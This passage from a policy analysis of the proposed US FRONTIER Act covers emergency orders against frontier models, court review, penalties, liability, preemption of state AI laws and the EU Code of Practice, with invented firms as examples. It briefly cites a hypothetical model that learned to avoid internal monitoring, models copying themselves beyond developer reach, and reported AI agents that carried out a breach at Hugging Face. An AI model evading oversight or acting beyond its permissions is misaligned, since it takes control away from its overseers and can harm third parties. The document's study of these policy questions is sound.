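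An order is provisional at first, and the Secretary needs only a preliminary determination to issue it. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing that there is no time.

In the earlier example, Cobalt's IVO found that a model had learned to avoid internal monitoring and referred the matter to the Secretary on May 13. Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order the next day and both sides use nearly all the time the Act allows.

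| Day | Date | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | May 14 | The Secretary serves the provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 3 | May 17 | Deadline for sending the order to four congressional committees |
| 10 | May 24 | Cobalt requests a hearing on the last possible day |
| 40 | June 23 | The Secretary holds the hearing and decides by this date |
| 44 | June 27 | The Secretary issues a final order, which replaces the provisional one |
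| 45 | June 28 | The provisional order would have lapsed |
| 134 | September 25 | The final order lapses unless the Secretary has renewed it |

The decision on day 40 leaves the Secretary five days to issue the final order. The Act normally allows seven days after a hearing decision, but the provisional order cannot last beyond day 45, so the Secretary gets the full seven only by deciding on or before day 38. If Cobalt had asked for its hearing on day 1, the decision would have been due by day 31 and the provisional order would have lapsed by day 38.

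The Secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional order is in effect, and cannot issue a second provisional order on the same activity without materially different facts. If the Secretary's lawyers missed the deadline and finished the paperwork on June 29, Cobalt could switch the model back on, and the government would have to wait for something new to go wrong. Extending the provisional order automatically for a week after any hearing decision would prevent this with little burden on developers.

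A developer that does not ask for a hearing can face a final order as soon as the ten days are over. Each final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that time. The developer can apply at any point to have the order lifted, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. The Secretary must lift the order if the developer has met its conditions or the danger has passed.

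A final order needs written reasons. It also needs a technical assessment, but only if the Secretary has published methods for judging this kind of risk. The Act does not require the Secretary to publish any, so a Secretary who publishes none can issue a final order without an assessment. Congress could correct this by setting a deadline for publication.

### The burden of proof and the courts

At the hearing, the government has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, and it must give the developer all the information it relied on. The Act does not define the phrase, but federal contracting rules also use it for suspending a contractor, where it means enough information to support a reasonable belief. This is a lower standard than the usual civil one of more likely than not. A low standard makes sense for the first few days of an emergency, when waiting for proof could be fatal,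 but it is harder to defend after 40 days. The hearing officer also works for the Secretary and would be judging the Secretary's own order.

Courts cannot review a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one, except on a claim that the law or the Secretary's authority violates the Constitution. If a provisional order lapses without a final one, the developer apparently never gets ordinary court review, so a Secretary could take a model off the market for 45 days on weak evidence and never have to defend the order before a judge. For comparison, the June restrictions on Anthropic lasted less than half that long.

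The Secretary does not have to publish provisional orders, although Congress would receive them. Letting a developer ask a judge for an urgent review after, say, 14 days would limit abuse and still leave the government free to act immediately.

A developer can challenge a final order only in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The court must set a schedule within 10 days of the lawsuit, but the order stays in force unless the court suspends it. The judge can overturn the order if it is arbitrary, capricious or unlawful. Under this standard, the judge mostly checks whether the Secretary considered the evidence and gave a rational explanation, so a developer could lose even if the judge would have decided differently. Appeals go to the D.C. Circuit.

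### Closing other federal routes

Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If an official tried another route, the action would be unenforceable and the developer could sue at once. A future law could create another route only if it expressly mentioned Section 8.

The clause seems to be a response to what happened to Anthropic in June, but it might not have prevented it. The ban applies only to actions taken wholly or substantially because of an imminent *catastrophic* risk. Commerce could say it was concerned about foreign access to sensitive technology, or about a cyber threat unlikely to cause $1 billion in damage. The government would then have to follow careful procedures to stop a model that might kill thousands of people, but could still use export controls against a less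 dangerous one. Congress would have to directly limit the use of export controls against AI models to close that gap.

A president could also claim constitutional authority over national security. Since the Supreme Court struck down President Truman's seizure of steel mills in 1952, courts have treated presidential power as weakest when it conflicts with a law passed by Congress. The clause would help a developer in such a case, though a judge might be reluctant to restore a model that the president called an immediate threat.

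Making Commerce the sole decision-maker also has a drawback. If the National Security Agency discovered a dangerous model and the Secretary refused to act, no other official could use a different power to stop the model on that ground. Congress could require the Secretary to explain a refusal to the committees that already receive emergency orders.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October, Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress that would have a federal judge in Washington decide whether to suspend a model at the Commerce Department's request, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. No other federal agency could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. The government would have to show a foreseeable, imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, and the risk would have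 to meet the same casualty or damage thresholds as the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

A judge's independence matters most when a company is in a political dispute with the administration, as Anthropic has been. Courts can also act quickly, since federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours. But a judge would probably know little about frontier models and would have to choose quickly between the two sides' experts.

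The draft appears narrower than the policy paper behind it. In its June framework, Anthropic (2026) offered lawmakers several options for blocking unsafe models. Under one, an agency could seek a remedy if a developer failed to publish a required risk report, used an unqualified evaluator, or denied an evaluator enough time or access. The agency could also act if the developer's own assessment or an independent evaluation found a significant catastrophic risk after accounting for safeguards. The remedies included fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrected the violation and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

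Those options did not require the agency to prove that a catastrophe was imminent. A developer could lose permission to release its next model for hiding its test results. This is practical because it is much easier to prove that a report is missing than that a disaster is coming. The reported draft would allow a block only for an imminent risk, although a company spokesperson told Reuters that the bill represented the framework's proposals.

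The framework also suggested limits on the government. An agency could act only on the listed violations, not on its own view of the risk, and would have to treat equally capable models alike. Temporary measures could expire unless a court upheld them. This expiry rule would fit well into the FRONTIER Act. The Secretary could still act on day 0 but would need a judge's approval to continue.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Senate Majority Leader John Thune joined Cruz and Klobuchar in drafting a separate bill on catastrophic risks, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Punchbowl, citing unnamed sources, reported that disagreements with Anthropic had put that bill on hold, according to the headline service Newsquawk. The disagreements were reportedly over Commerce's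 power to seek or issue orders.

The AI Kill Switch Act would require covered companies to keep the ability to stop their systems, under rules that the Department of Homeland Security would write within 90 days. The department could order a slowdown or shutdown after a covered incident, once it had consulted Commerce and intelligence officials, Broadband Breakfast reported. The FRONTIER Act has no comparable duty. An emergency order would achieve little if a model had copied itself to machines its developer could not find, so the power to issue one should come with a duty to keep a working off switch. Crowell & Moring saw support for mandatory kill switches emerging in both parties.

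### Penalties

The FRONTIER Act's ordinary fines go up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. They cover breaches such as failing to publish a framework, missing an incident report or refusing to hire an IVO. The limit for defying an emergency order is $10 million a day. Anyone who willfully defies such an order, or directs someone else to, also faces a criminal fine of up to $1 million and up to 10 years in prison.

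The maximum fines do not change with a company's size. The table spreads the three-year revenue of the invented firms evenly over each day.

| Firm | Revenue per day | $1 million daily fine | $10 million daily fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aster | $11,000 | 91 times revenue | 913 times revenue |
| Birch | $820,000 | 122% of revenue | 12 times revenue |
| Cobalt | $73 million | 1.4% of revenue | 14% of revenue |

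A full year of one continuing violation would cost Cobalt $365 million, about 1.4% of its revenue, which it might reasonably see as a business expense. Birch could not survive the same fine for long. A judge could fine Birch less, but could not fine Cobalt more than the limit unless it had committed several violations at once.

Even the higher fine may not deter a giant company. If the suspended model earned $30 million a day in profit, Cobalt would still make $20 million a day after paying the fine. The threat of prison for its executives is a stronger deterrent, and so is the court's duty to issue an injunction once the government shows that a company has violated an order or is about to. Anthropic's framework would instead scale civil penalties with global annual revenue and raise them for repeat violations. At 2% of revenue, for example, one violation would cost Cobalt over $500 million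 and Birch about $6 million.

State attorneys general who sign up to receive reports could also sue for ordinary fines and injunctions, but they would have no role in enforcing emergency orders. They would normally have to notify the federal government before suing, and the US Attorney General could join the case. If the US Attorney General sued separately over the same violations, the state case would have to wait. An administration friendly to a developer could therefore sue, settle for a small amount and possibly end the state's case as well.

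### Liability and insurance

Fines go to the government, so they do not compensate anyone a model has harmed. Liability law makes a company pay the people it harms, which also gives it a reason to prevent harms that no regulation mentions. The FRONTIER Act does not give the public a right to sue a developer for breaking the Act's rules. Injured people must rely on other law, such as negligence law, which the Act leaves in place except for giving IVOs near-immunity.

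Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. In the earlier example, a $100 million safeguard cut the probability of a $2 trillion epidemic from 0.75% to 0.25%, which reduced the expected loss to society by $10 billion. Suppose Birch has the same choice and is worth $10 billion. Birch cannot lose more than it has, so the safeguard reduces its own expected loss by only $50 million, half the safeguard's cost. If it cared only about money, Birch would not buy the safeguard, whereas Cobalt would if it were worth $500 billion, because its expected loss would fall by $2.5 billion.

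Compulsory insurance could narrow this gap. If the law required Birch to carry $50 billion of cover, the safeguard would reduce the insurer's expected loss by about $250 million, so the insurer would have reason to demand it or to charge much more without it. Weil and Arnold (2025) argued in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* that insurance complements clear liability law but cannot replace it. If victims are unlikely to win in court, the insurer expects to pay little and has no reason to inspect the companies it insures.

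Insurers would face the same difficulty as IVOs because they have no record of AI catastrophes to base prices on. A single incident could also cost more than the whole insurance market can pay. The United States dealt with both problems in nuclear power through the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Operators now buy private insurance for each site, and if an accident at any plant costs more than that insurance covers, they must all contribute to a shared pool. The law also limits their total liability. The pool gives each operator a financial interest in its competitors' safety. Frontier developers could pool risk similarly, although a very low liability limit would bring back the problem that Birch illustrates.

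Victims would also have trouble proving their cases. If a terrorist used a model's advice to make a weapon, the developer could argue that the terrorist caused the deaths or that the same advice was available elsewhere. Safety frameworks and audit reports could help show what a careful developer would have done. Anthropic says in its framework that complying with federal rules should not by itself protect a developer from liability under state law. Lau and colleagues reported that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has also called for AI liability rules, mandatory incident reporting and a government power to halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks.

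### What the trade associations have said

The seven associations compared earlier have taken no position on powers to stop a model in their public letters, statements and testimony. There is little evidence of their views on licensing. ITI praised Trump's June executive order, which expressly rules out mandatory licensing, so it presumably prefers voluntary testing to prior approval. CCIA raised licensing only when it asked whether Illinois should license auditors.

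The trade associations have also said little about private lawsuits over frontier models. The US Chamber of Commerce has for years opposed letting individuals sue under privacy laws, and would probably oppose a similar right for frontier models. BSA's request that each company answer only for what it knows and controls would matter a great deal in such cases. A software company that built a product on someone else's model would want the developer to pay for a hidden flaw, while the developer might blame the way the company used the model.

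Emergency orders deserve more attention from the associations, because most of their members are customers of frontier developers. When Anthropic disabled its models in June, every business that relied on them lost access. Under the FRONTIER Act, only the developer can ask for a hearing or apply to have an order lifted. A customer that knows about an order and helps the developer get around it could face the $10 million daily fine. BSA or ITI could accept the Secretary's power to stop a model and still ask that customers receive prompt notice, and that the Secretary consider whether a hospital or power company needs time to switch to another system.

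## Federal law and state law

California, New York and Illinois already impose many of the duties that the FRONTIER Act would create, so Congress has to decide what happens to their laws. Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it. Congress can also write an express preemption clause, which displaces state law on a subject whether or not it conflicts with federal law. Without such a clause, judges will still set aside a state rule if a company cannot obey both laws or if the rule obstructs what Congress was trying to do, which lawyers call conflict preemption.

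### Ceilings, floors and freezes

Under a federal ceiling, states cannot set stricter rules than the federal one. The FRESH Act, a draft food-safety bill from Representative Kat Cammack, is an unusually clear example. It would override state requirements on food and food packaging that are "not identical to" the federal ones, according to Legal 500's *The FRESH Act Could Upend The Patchwork Of State PFAS Laws* (2026). A state could lose its ban on a packaging chemical that the federal government allows.

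The federal minimum wage is a floor. States may set a higher wage, and an employer satisfies both laws by paying the higher one.

A freeze, or moratorium, bars states from regulating a subject for a set number of years. Congress can enact one with or without federal rules. Without them, the subject is left almost unregulated until the freeze ends.

### Attempts to displace state AI laws

The broadest attempt to block state AI laws was a ten-year moratorium on state and local regulation of AI models and systems, which the House passed in May 2025 as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. It would have stopped states from enforcing almost any law that singled out AI, including rules on chatbots and hiring, without putting federal rules in their place. The Senate's version tied the moratorium to federal broadband money, but on July 1 senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Ted Cruz, who had championed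 the moratorium, voted with the majority.

*State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) called the vote a clear rejection of the moratorium but argued that the pressure to centralize authority would persist. By November, House Republican leaders were considering adding preemption to the annual defense bill, with Trump's support, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025). Congress passed the bill without preemption.

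Trump then tried to act alone through Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025. He directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband funds (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Neither measure displaces a state law. To block a state law, the task force must persuade a judge that it violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute, and Congress has passed no frontier AI statute. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wrote that the president had no authority to "eliminate" state laws.

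Legal pressure can help change a state law without a court ruling. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which regulated the use of AI in important decisions such as hiring. On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices. EPIC complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may only have hastened the change, since Polis had always doubted the original law and the legislature had already postponed it. On July 1 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly preempt a law like Colorado's where the state law conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the commission had no power to preempt state law.

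A White House letter may have been enough to stop a bill in Utah. Representative Doug Fiefia's HB 286, which would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, passed a House committee without dissent. On February 12 the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast. The bill died in the Senate. Utah's Republican voters apparently did not hold the bill against Fiefia, who unseated a state senator in the June primary with 69.5% of the vote. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) described similar pressure on Republicans in Florida.

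In a March 20 framework, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". IAPP's *A view from DC* noted that the framework also included a warning against creating a new federal rulemaking body. The administration was therefore asking for national uniformity with very little new federal regulation. The framework was only a recommendation and did not displace any state law.

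Two days earlier, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had released a draft bill whose preemption provisions seem to conflict. It would preempt state rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, according to a summary from her office. But it would also explicitly let states enact greater protections than its own, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). A developer might have needed a court to decide whether a stricter state safety law still applied.

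The June draft of the Great American AI Act combined federal duties with a three-year bar on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States would have kept their generally applicable laws and their authority over anything that happens at or after a model's deployment (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). State attorneys general could also have helped enforce the federal rules. A fact sheet from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) called this "cooperative federalism".

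The line between development and deployment is hard to apply to frontier safety, because a safety framework governs both how a company trains a model and whether the company releases it. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026) warned that the bill would leave states unable to enact or enforce laws on AI development, but the Washington Examiner reported that the draft bill would not override Illinois's new frontier law.

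Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, replaced the freeze with a ceiling on three subjects. The new clause covers fewer subjects than the freeze but has no end date. The change satisfied Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticized the June draft and now backs the bill, according to the office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

On November 19 Trahan released a summary of a rewrite that would turn the clause into what she called "floor preemption". The federal act would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Broadband Breakfast reported that she had not released the full text as of November 29, so the public does not yet know how the bill would define "more protective".

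### Four state rules under section 9(b)

Section 9(b) of the U.S. House of Representatives bill forbids states to "adopt or enforce" requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning the disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting.

The bill does not define "new". If the word refers to duties that a state creates after the federal law passes, SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 would survive. It could also have a broader meaning, covering any duties beyond those in the federal law. In July, Trahan's office supported the broader reading by naming those three laws as the clause's targets in its summary. The words "or enforce" also suggest that Congress would displace existing laws. But a court would start from the text and might give the summary little weight, so Congress should name the laws or delete "new".

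The table assumes that the clause applies to existing laws. The floor column also assumes that Trahan keeps the July bill's exceptions for other kinds of state law.

| State rule | Ten-year moratorium | June draft | Section 9(b) | Trahan's floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers must publish a safety framework | Displaced | Disputed | Displaced | Stands if more protective |
| Developers must have an outside audit | Displaced | Disputed | Displaced | Stands if more protective |
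| Chatbots must protect minors | Displaced | Stands if it governs use | Stands | Stands |
| Employers must limit or disclose their use of AI | Displaced | Stands | Stands | Stands |

A duty to publish a safety framework, like California's, clearly falls under the first subject. But California also requires developers to implement and comply with their frameworks, which is not a form of disclosure. The state could argue that this second requirement survives, although it would be hard to enforce without the published document.

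Under Trahan's floor, California would have to show that its rule was more protective, and both sides would have good arguments. California's list covers the risks of internal use, which the July bill's list leaves out. But the federal bill allows for official minimum requirements and applies to mid-sized laboratories like the fictional Birch.

An audit mandate like Illinois's would also fall under section 9(b). Its second subject includes state requirements to give an auditor access to model weights or training data. If federal law were only a floor, Illinois would have a fairly strong case for keeping its audit, which covers more than the FRONTIER Act's annual one. Cobalt, the invented giant, would then need an Illinois audit, a federal audit and an IVO assessment. One firm could probably do the first two using much of the same evidence.

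Section 9(c) preserves state laws "specifically relating to the protection of minors" from harms that arise in using AI, so a chatbot rule protecting minors is safe. The exception applies even if the state puts the duty on the developer. Utah could therefore have kept HB 286's child protection plans for popular chatbots, but not its public safety plans or incident reports.

The protection for minors matters because the third subject is broad. It covers reports to government of "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", whether or not the incident is catastrophic. If a state required developers to report cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm, the protection would cover the rule for minors, but the rule could be challenged for adults. A rule requiring the developer of a diagnostic model to report injuries to patients could also be challenged. A judge might read the subject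 more narrowly because its heading refers to frontier AI, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding "frontier" to the text.

States could also keep a rule on employers' use of AI, because section 9(c) protects laws on deployers and users, including civil rights laws. An employer that trains or owns its hiring software counts as a developer under section 9(d), so the exception would not protect the rule as applied to that employer. But a rule against biased hiring has nothing to do with catastrophic risk, so it would normally fall outside the three subjects anyway.

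### Gaps that section 9(b) would leave

Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing some duties that the federal act does not replace. The act would not require Aster, the hypothetical start-up with little revenue and $2.4 billion in AI spending, to publish a safety framework, and states could not require one either. Congress could fix this by displacing a state duty only for developers that have the matching federal duty.

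The clause leaves states more power in other areas. It does not mention whistleblowers, so California could keep protecting them even though the FRONTIER Act does not. It also does not clearly prevent a state from setting a safety standard, such as a limit on how much help a model may give with a biological weapon. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that on November 18 California unveiled recommendations that included safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways to respond to emergencies. Under section 9(b), the state might be able to set those standards but not require an outside check or official approval before release.

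Timing is another weakness. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected that the state laws would stop applying immediately, while the federal market for verifiers would take years to develop. If Congress enacted the bill on July 1, 2027, Cobalt would no longer have to publish a framework under state law, and its federal framework would not be due until July 1, 2028. Illinois's audit requirement would end a year before the federal deadline for hiring an auditor. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise welcomed the bill, asked the sponsors to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready (Capitol Releases). This would add very little burden for companies, since they already comply with those laws or are preparing to.

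### The industry's case for one standard

The CCIA, the trade association that has argued most publicly for preemption, objects to differences between state laws as well as to their strictness. At a December 1 panel, its chief executive, Matt Schruers, gave the example of online safety rules that require a service to verify users' ages while restricting the collection or storage of the personal information it could use to do so, Keith reported. Because these requirements conflict, a company cannot satisfy both by following the stricter one.

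Schruers also worried that states would define AI products differently. Suppose one state defines a chatbot as any program that holds a conversation, and another includes only programs designed for companionship. The maker of a homework tutor would have to comply with the first law and might spend a good deal on lawyers to confirm that the second does not apply. If a third state covers tutors only when they remember earlier conversations, the company might have to build a different version.

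These costs burden small firms most because much of the work is the same whatever a company's size. If complying with ten state laws cost $2 million a year, that would be 5% of revenue for Dune, the invented accounting-software company, and less than 0.01% for Cobalt. Schruers warned that some services might leave states where compliance became too difficult. Megan Stokes, CCIA's state director, told Capitol News Illinois that conflicting laws would hurt start-ups and make the country less competitive (CBS News' *With new Democratic Congress incoming, Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal*). Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed the June draft, said that 50 different laws could leave America behind China (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*).

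The CCIA made the same argument when it asked Connecticut's governor to veto SB 5, a broad AI bill that the governor signed anyway. It warned that the bill "risks creating a fragmented regulatory environment". That objection would apply to almost any state AI law, however sensible its contents.

The CCIA's chief economist counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which states enacted 131, and estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But few of the enacted laws concern frontier safety. The California, New York and Illinois laws closely resemble one another, and their heaviest duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so they would place little burden on Dune.

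Section 9(b) therefore addresses the industry's main complaint poorly. Stokes was worried about conflicting rules on frontier models, chatbots, and uses such as education and therapy. Section 9(b) would replace three similar frontier laws and leave most other state AI rules in place. It would be more useful to companies if frontier laws began to diverge, which could happen soon. Illinois has already added audits to the earlier laws' model, and California's new recommendations go further.

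### The case for leaving states free to act

State lawmakers argue that they acted because Congress did not. In a June 16 letter, 203 lawmakers from 42 states opposed the three-year freeze. Fiefia, one of the signers, told the December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI". That criticism applies even more strongly to section 9(b), which would last until Congress changed it. Fiefia also called the states "laboratories of democracy". The FRONTIER Act is evidence for this, because its framework and incident-reporting duties closely follow California's and New York's.

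ARI's president, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, said the June draft would turn a floor for state legislation into "a federal ceiling", as quoted by ArcaMax. He argued that states had served as a backstop on technology for two decades while Congress stalled. If Congress sets a ceiling and then fails to update it, states cannot step in to address new dangers. The one-way thresholds in the FRONTIER Act would make this worse, because the Under Secretary could not extend the law to cheaper models either.

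Some state officials accept part of the industry's argument. Fiefia would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states, which is roughly the division in section 9. Daniel Didech, an Illinois state representative, told Capitol News Illinois that a robust federal law on catastrophic risk would be better than 50 different state laws. Support from both depends largely on whether the federal law is strong enough to replace the state laws it removes. Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, wants federal rules but insists that they build on state law without overriding it.

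The 203 lawmakers also feared that the technology industry would "weaponize" a preemption clause in court. Such lawsuits could weaken a state law even if the industry eventually lost. Suppose Illinois sues Cobalt for refusing to hire an auditor. Cobalt argues that federal law displaced the duty, and the two sides litigate for two years over what "new substantive obligations" means. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, so the case could easily cost the state more than it recovered. An attorney general with a small budget might not bring the next case, and legislators might leave a useful duty out of their next bill because their lawyers weren't sure it would survive a court challenge.

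Colorado's retreat makes this fear believable, even though no federal preemption clause was involved. Vague wording would add to the danger, because a developer could dispute the meaning of "new" and "safety or security incidents", and perhaps of "more protective".

### Whether a floor gives companies any uniformity

A federal floor that displaces only weaker state laws would remove some duplication but otherwise change little for a company that already has to meet a stricter federal rule. If the federal deadline for reporting incidents replaced California's longer one, Cobalt would have one fewer set of rules to follow in an emergency. But each new state law that went beyond the federal one would add to its work.

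State rules on frontier safety can differ in kind as well as in strictness, so following the strictest one may not satisfy the others. With minimum wages, by contrast, a company can always comply by paying the highest amount. If Illinois required one type of auditor and New York required another, Cobalt would need both.

Where rules differ only in strictness, Cobalt would probably follow the strictest one everywhere, because it trains one model for the whole country. The most demanding state would then set a uniform standard for companies. California's legislature, which people in Utah don't elect, could decide what safeguards a model needs before they can use it. Supporters of a floor can reply that a catastrophe could also cross state lines, so California has a legitimate interest in models that companies build or use elsewhere.

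EPIC's Butler told the December panel that Congress should match the strongest state protections and let conflict preemption deal with direct contradictions. States would then have less reason to pass their own frontier laws, which is plausible for legislators like Didech, who would prefer a federal rule. But states would not be bound to hold back, and California could still adopt its new recommendations. A company that wants guaranteed uniformity needs a federal ceiling on state rules, at least on some subjects.

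### Who decides that a state law is more protective

Trahan's floor also needs someone to compare state laws with the federal act. Existing federal laws offer several models.

Congress could leave the decision to judges. Federal health privacy rules preserve state laws that are "more stringent", define the term in some detail, and leave courts to apply it case by case. Judges are independent of the administration, but they take years to decide, and courts in different regions could reach different answers. During that time, companies would have no upper limit on what states could require of them and no clear minimum standard to meet.

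A federal agency could answer faster. Under the financial privacy law of 1999, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau can determine whether a state's rules give consumers greater protection. The equivalent for frontier AI would probably be the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Secretary of Commerce could replace at any time. An administration like the one that opposed HB 286 could use the decision to remove state laws it disliked. It would be safer to keep a state law in force until a court had reviewed the agency's finding.

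The Clean Air Act, which Trahan's office cited as an example of cooperative federalism, lets California set its own vehicle emission standards if the state first determines that they are, "in the aggregate", at least as protective as the federal ones. The Environmental Protection Agency must then grant a waiver unless it finds one of a few specified faults. The waivers still depend on federal politics. In 2025 Congress and Trump revoked them for three of California's vehicle rules.

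The phrase "in the aggregate" also matters because California's SB 53 is weaker than the July bill in some respects and stronger in others. If the decision-maker compared the laws as a whole, California would keep either all of its law or none of it. If the decision-maker compared them clause by clause, a developer might follow the federal deadline for incidents and California's broader ban on false statements. Comparing by clause preserves more protection but gives companies more complicated rules.

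People can reasonably disagree about which rules are more protective. If a state required developers to publish more detail about their safeguards than federal law does, outsiders could find more mistakes, but attackers might also learn how to get around the safeguards. A developer could argue in good faith that the federal rule protected people better because it required less disclosure.

Congress could settle many of these disputes in the text of the law. It could specify that a shorter deadline, a wider definition of an incident or an additional audit always counts as more protective. It could also let a single federal filing satisfy every state, with an attachment for any extra information a state requires. States would still decide how much safety to require, and companies would file one form in one place. This falls well short of the ceiling the associations want. But Schruers told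 the panel that the objective was harmonization, not really "preemption for its own sake", and a common filing would provide some harmonization.

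## How other governments have built their rules

Even if Congress adopted a single national standard, American developers would have to follow foreign law. The European Union regulates frontier developers under its 2024 AI Act, which covers any company offering models in the EU's 27 member countries. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to examine those models, restrict their sale and fine their developers. Australia, South Korea and the United Kingdom have chosen lighter systems.

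### Which models the EU covers

The AI Act's heaviest rules for models apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk from the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes a model has those capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. At the rental price used earlier, a training run of that size costs about $14 million.

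A developer, which the Act calls a provider, must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer may argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, and it must adjust the threshold as technology changes. It could therefore cover a capable model like DeepSeek's R1, whose base model took about a third of the threshold compute. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it.

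The EU has no revenue test, so the hypothetical start-up Aster would have the same basic duties as the giant Cobalt once it offered its model in Europe. Small firms may get simpler procedures, though.

The Commission's guidelines also address cases like that of Dune, the software company that fine-tuned someone else's model. A company that modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Dune's threshold would be 10^26 operations, and it used 10^23. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but they are much clearer than the FRONTIER Act. Someone who used little compute to strip the safeguards from an open model would still fall below the threshold.

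The EU AI Act's *Article 55* gives developers of systemic-risk models four duties:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses;
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from the model's development;
- document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay";
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

The article does not define an acceptable level of risk or give a reporting deadline in days. The Code of Practice has more detail.

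### The Code of Practice

Independent experts wrote the Code, which the Commission published on July 10, 2025. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS 2025) counted 40 measures in it on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter concerns only models with systemic risk.

Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must comply with the Act either way. A signatory can demonstrate compliance by following the Code, although *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that this is not conclusive evidence. A company that doesn't sign has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

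Each signatory writes a safety framework that divides every major risk into tiers. The signatory must justify the level of risk it accepts, describe the safeguards each tier would need, and estimate when its models will reach the next tier. That estimate would give officials time to prepare for a dangerous capability, but no American frontier AI law requires it.

Suppose Cobalt learns on March 1 that a training run will cross the threshold, and notifies the Commission on March 15. It must confirm its framework by April 12, and in any case at least two weeks before release. The Commission's AI Office gets an unredacted copy within five business days. Before release, Cobalt must also identify and analyze the model's risks and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. Cobalt also gives the AI Office a report on the model before releasing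 it.

Cobalt still chooses its own risk tiers, as it would in California, but its framework must be "state-of-the-art", and a regulator who thinks it is too weak can challenge it. The AI Office has begun to limit what companies can write in their frameworks. "Marginal risk" clauses let a developer relax its safeguards because similar models are already available elsewhere. In July 2026 the AI Office told signatories that they could use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence, according to *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*.

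The Code also requires outside testing. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* quotes the commitment to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test models. A developer is exempt if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searches properly and cannot find an evaluator. The second exemption addresses CCIA's objection in Illinois that there are too few qualified auditors, but it also gives developers an incentive to conclude that nobody is suitable.

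Signatories to the EU's GPAI Code of Practice must assign four kinds of responsibility within the company: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the system works. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) found that this measure needed more clarification than the measures on resources and risk culture, and gave companies a checklist.

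The Code allows two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. These deadlines come from the Code, although the law firm BCLP attributed them to the Act. Cybersecurity breaches appear to include attacks carried out by a model, so the Hugging Face breach would probably be reportable even if nobody was injured, and whether or not it counted as "loss of control". A report would have been due by July 25, counting from when OpenAI discovered its agents' role. Commission officials said both OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their incidents before disclosing them publicly, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

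### Who signed and who refused

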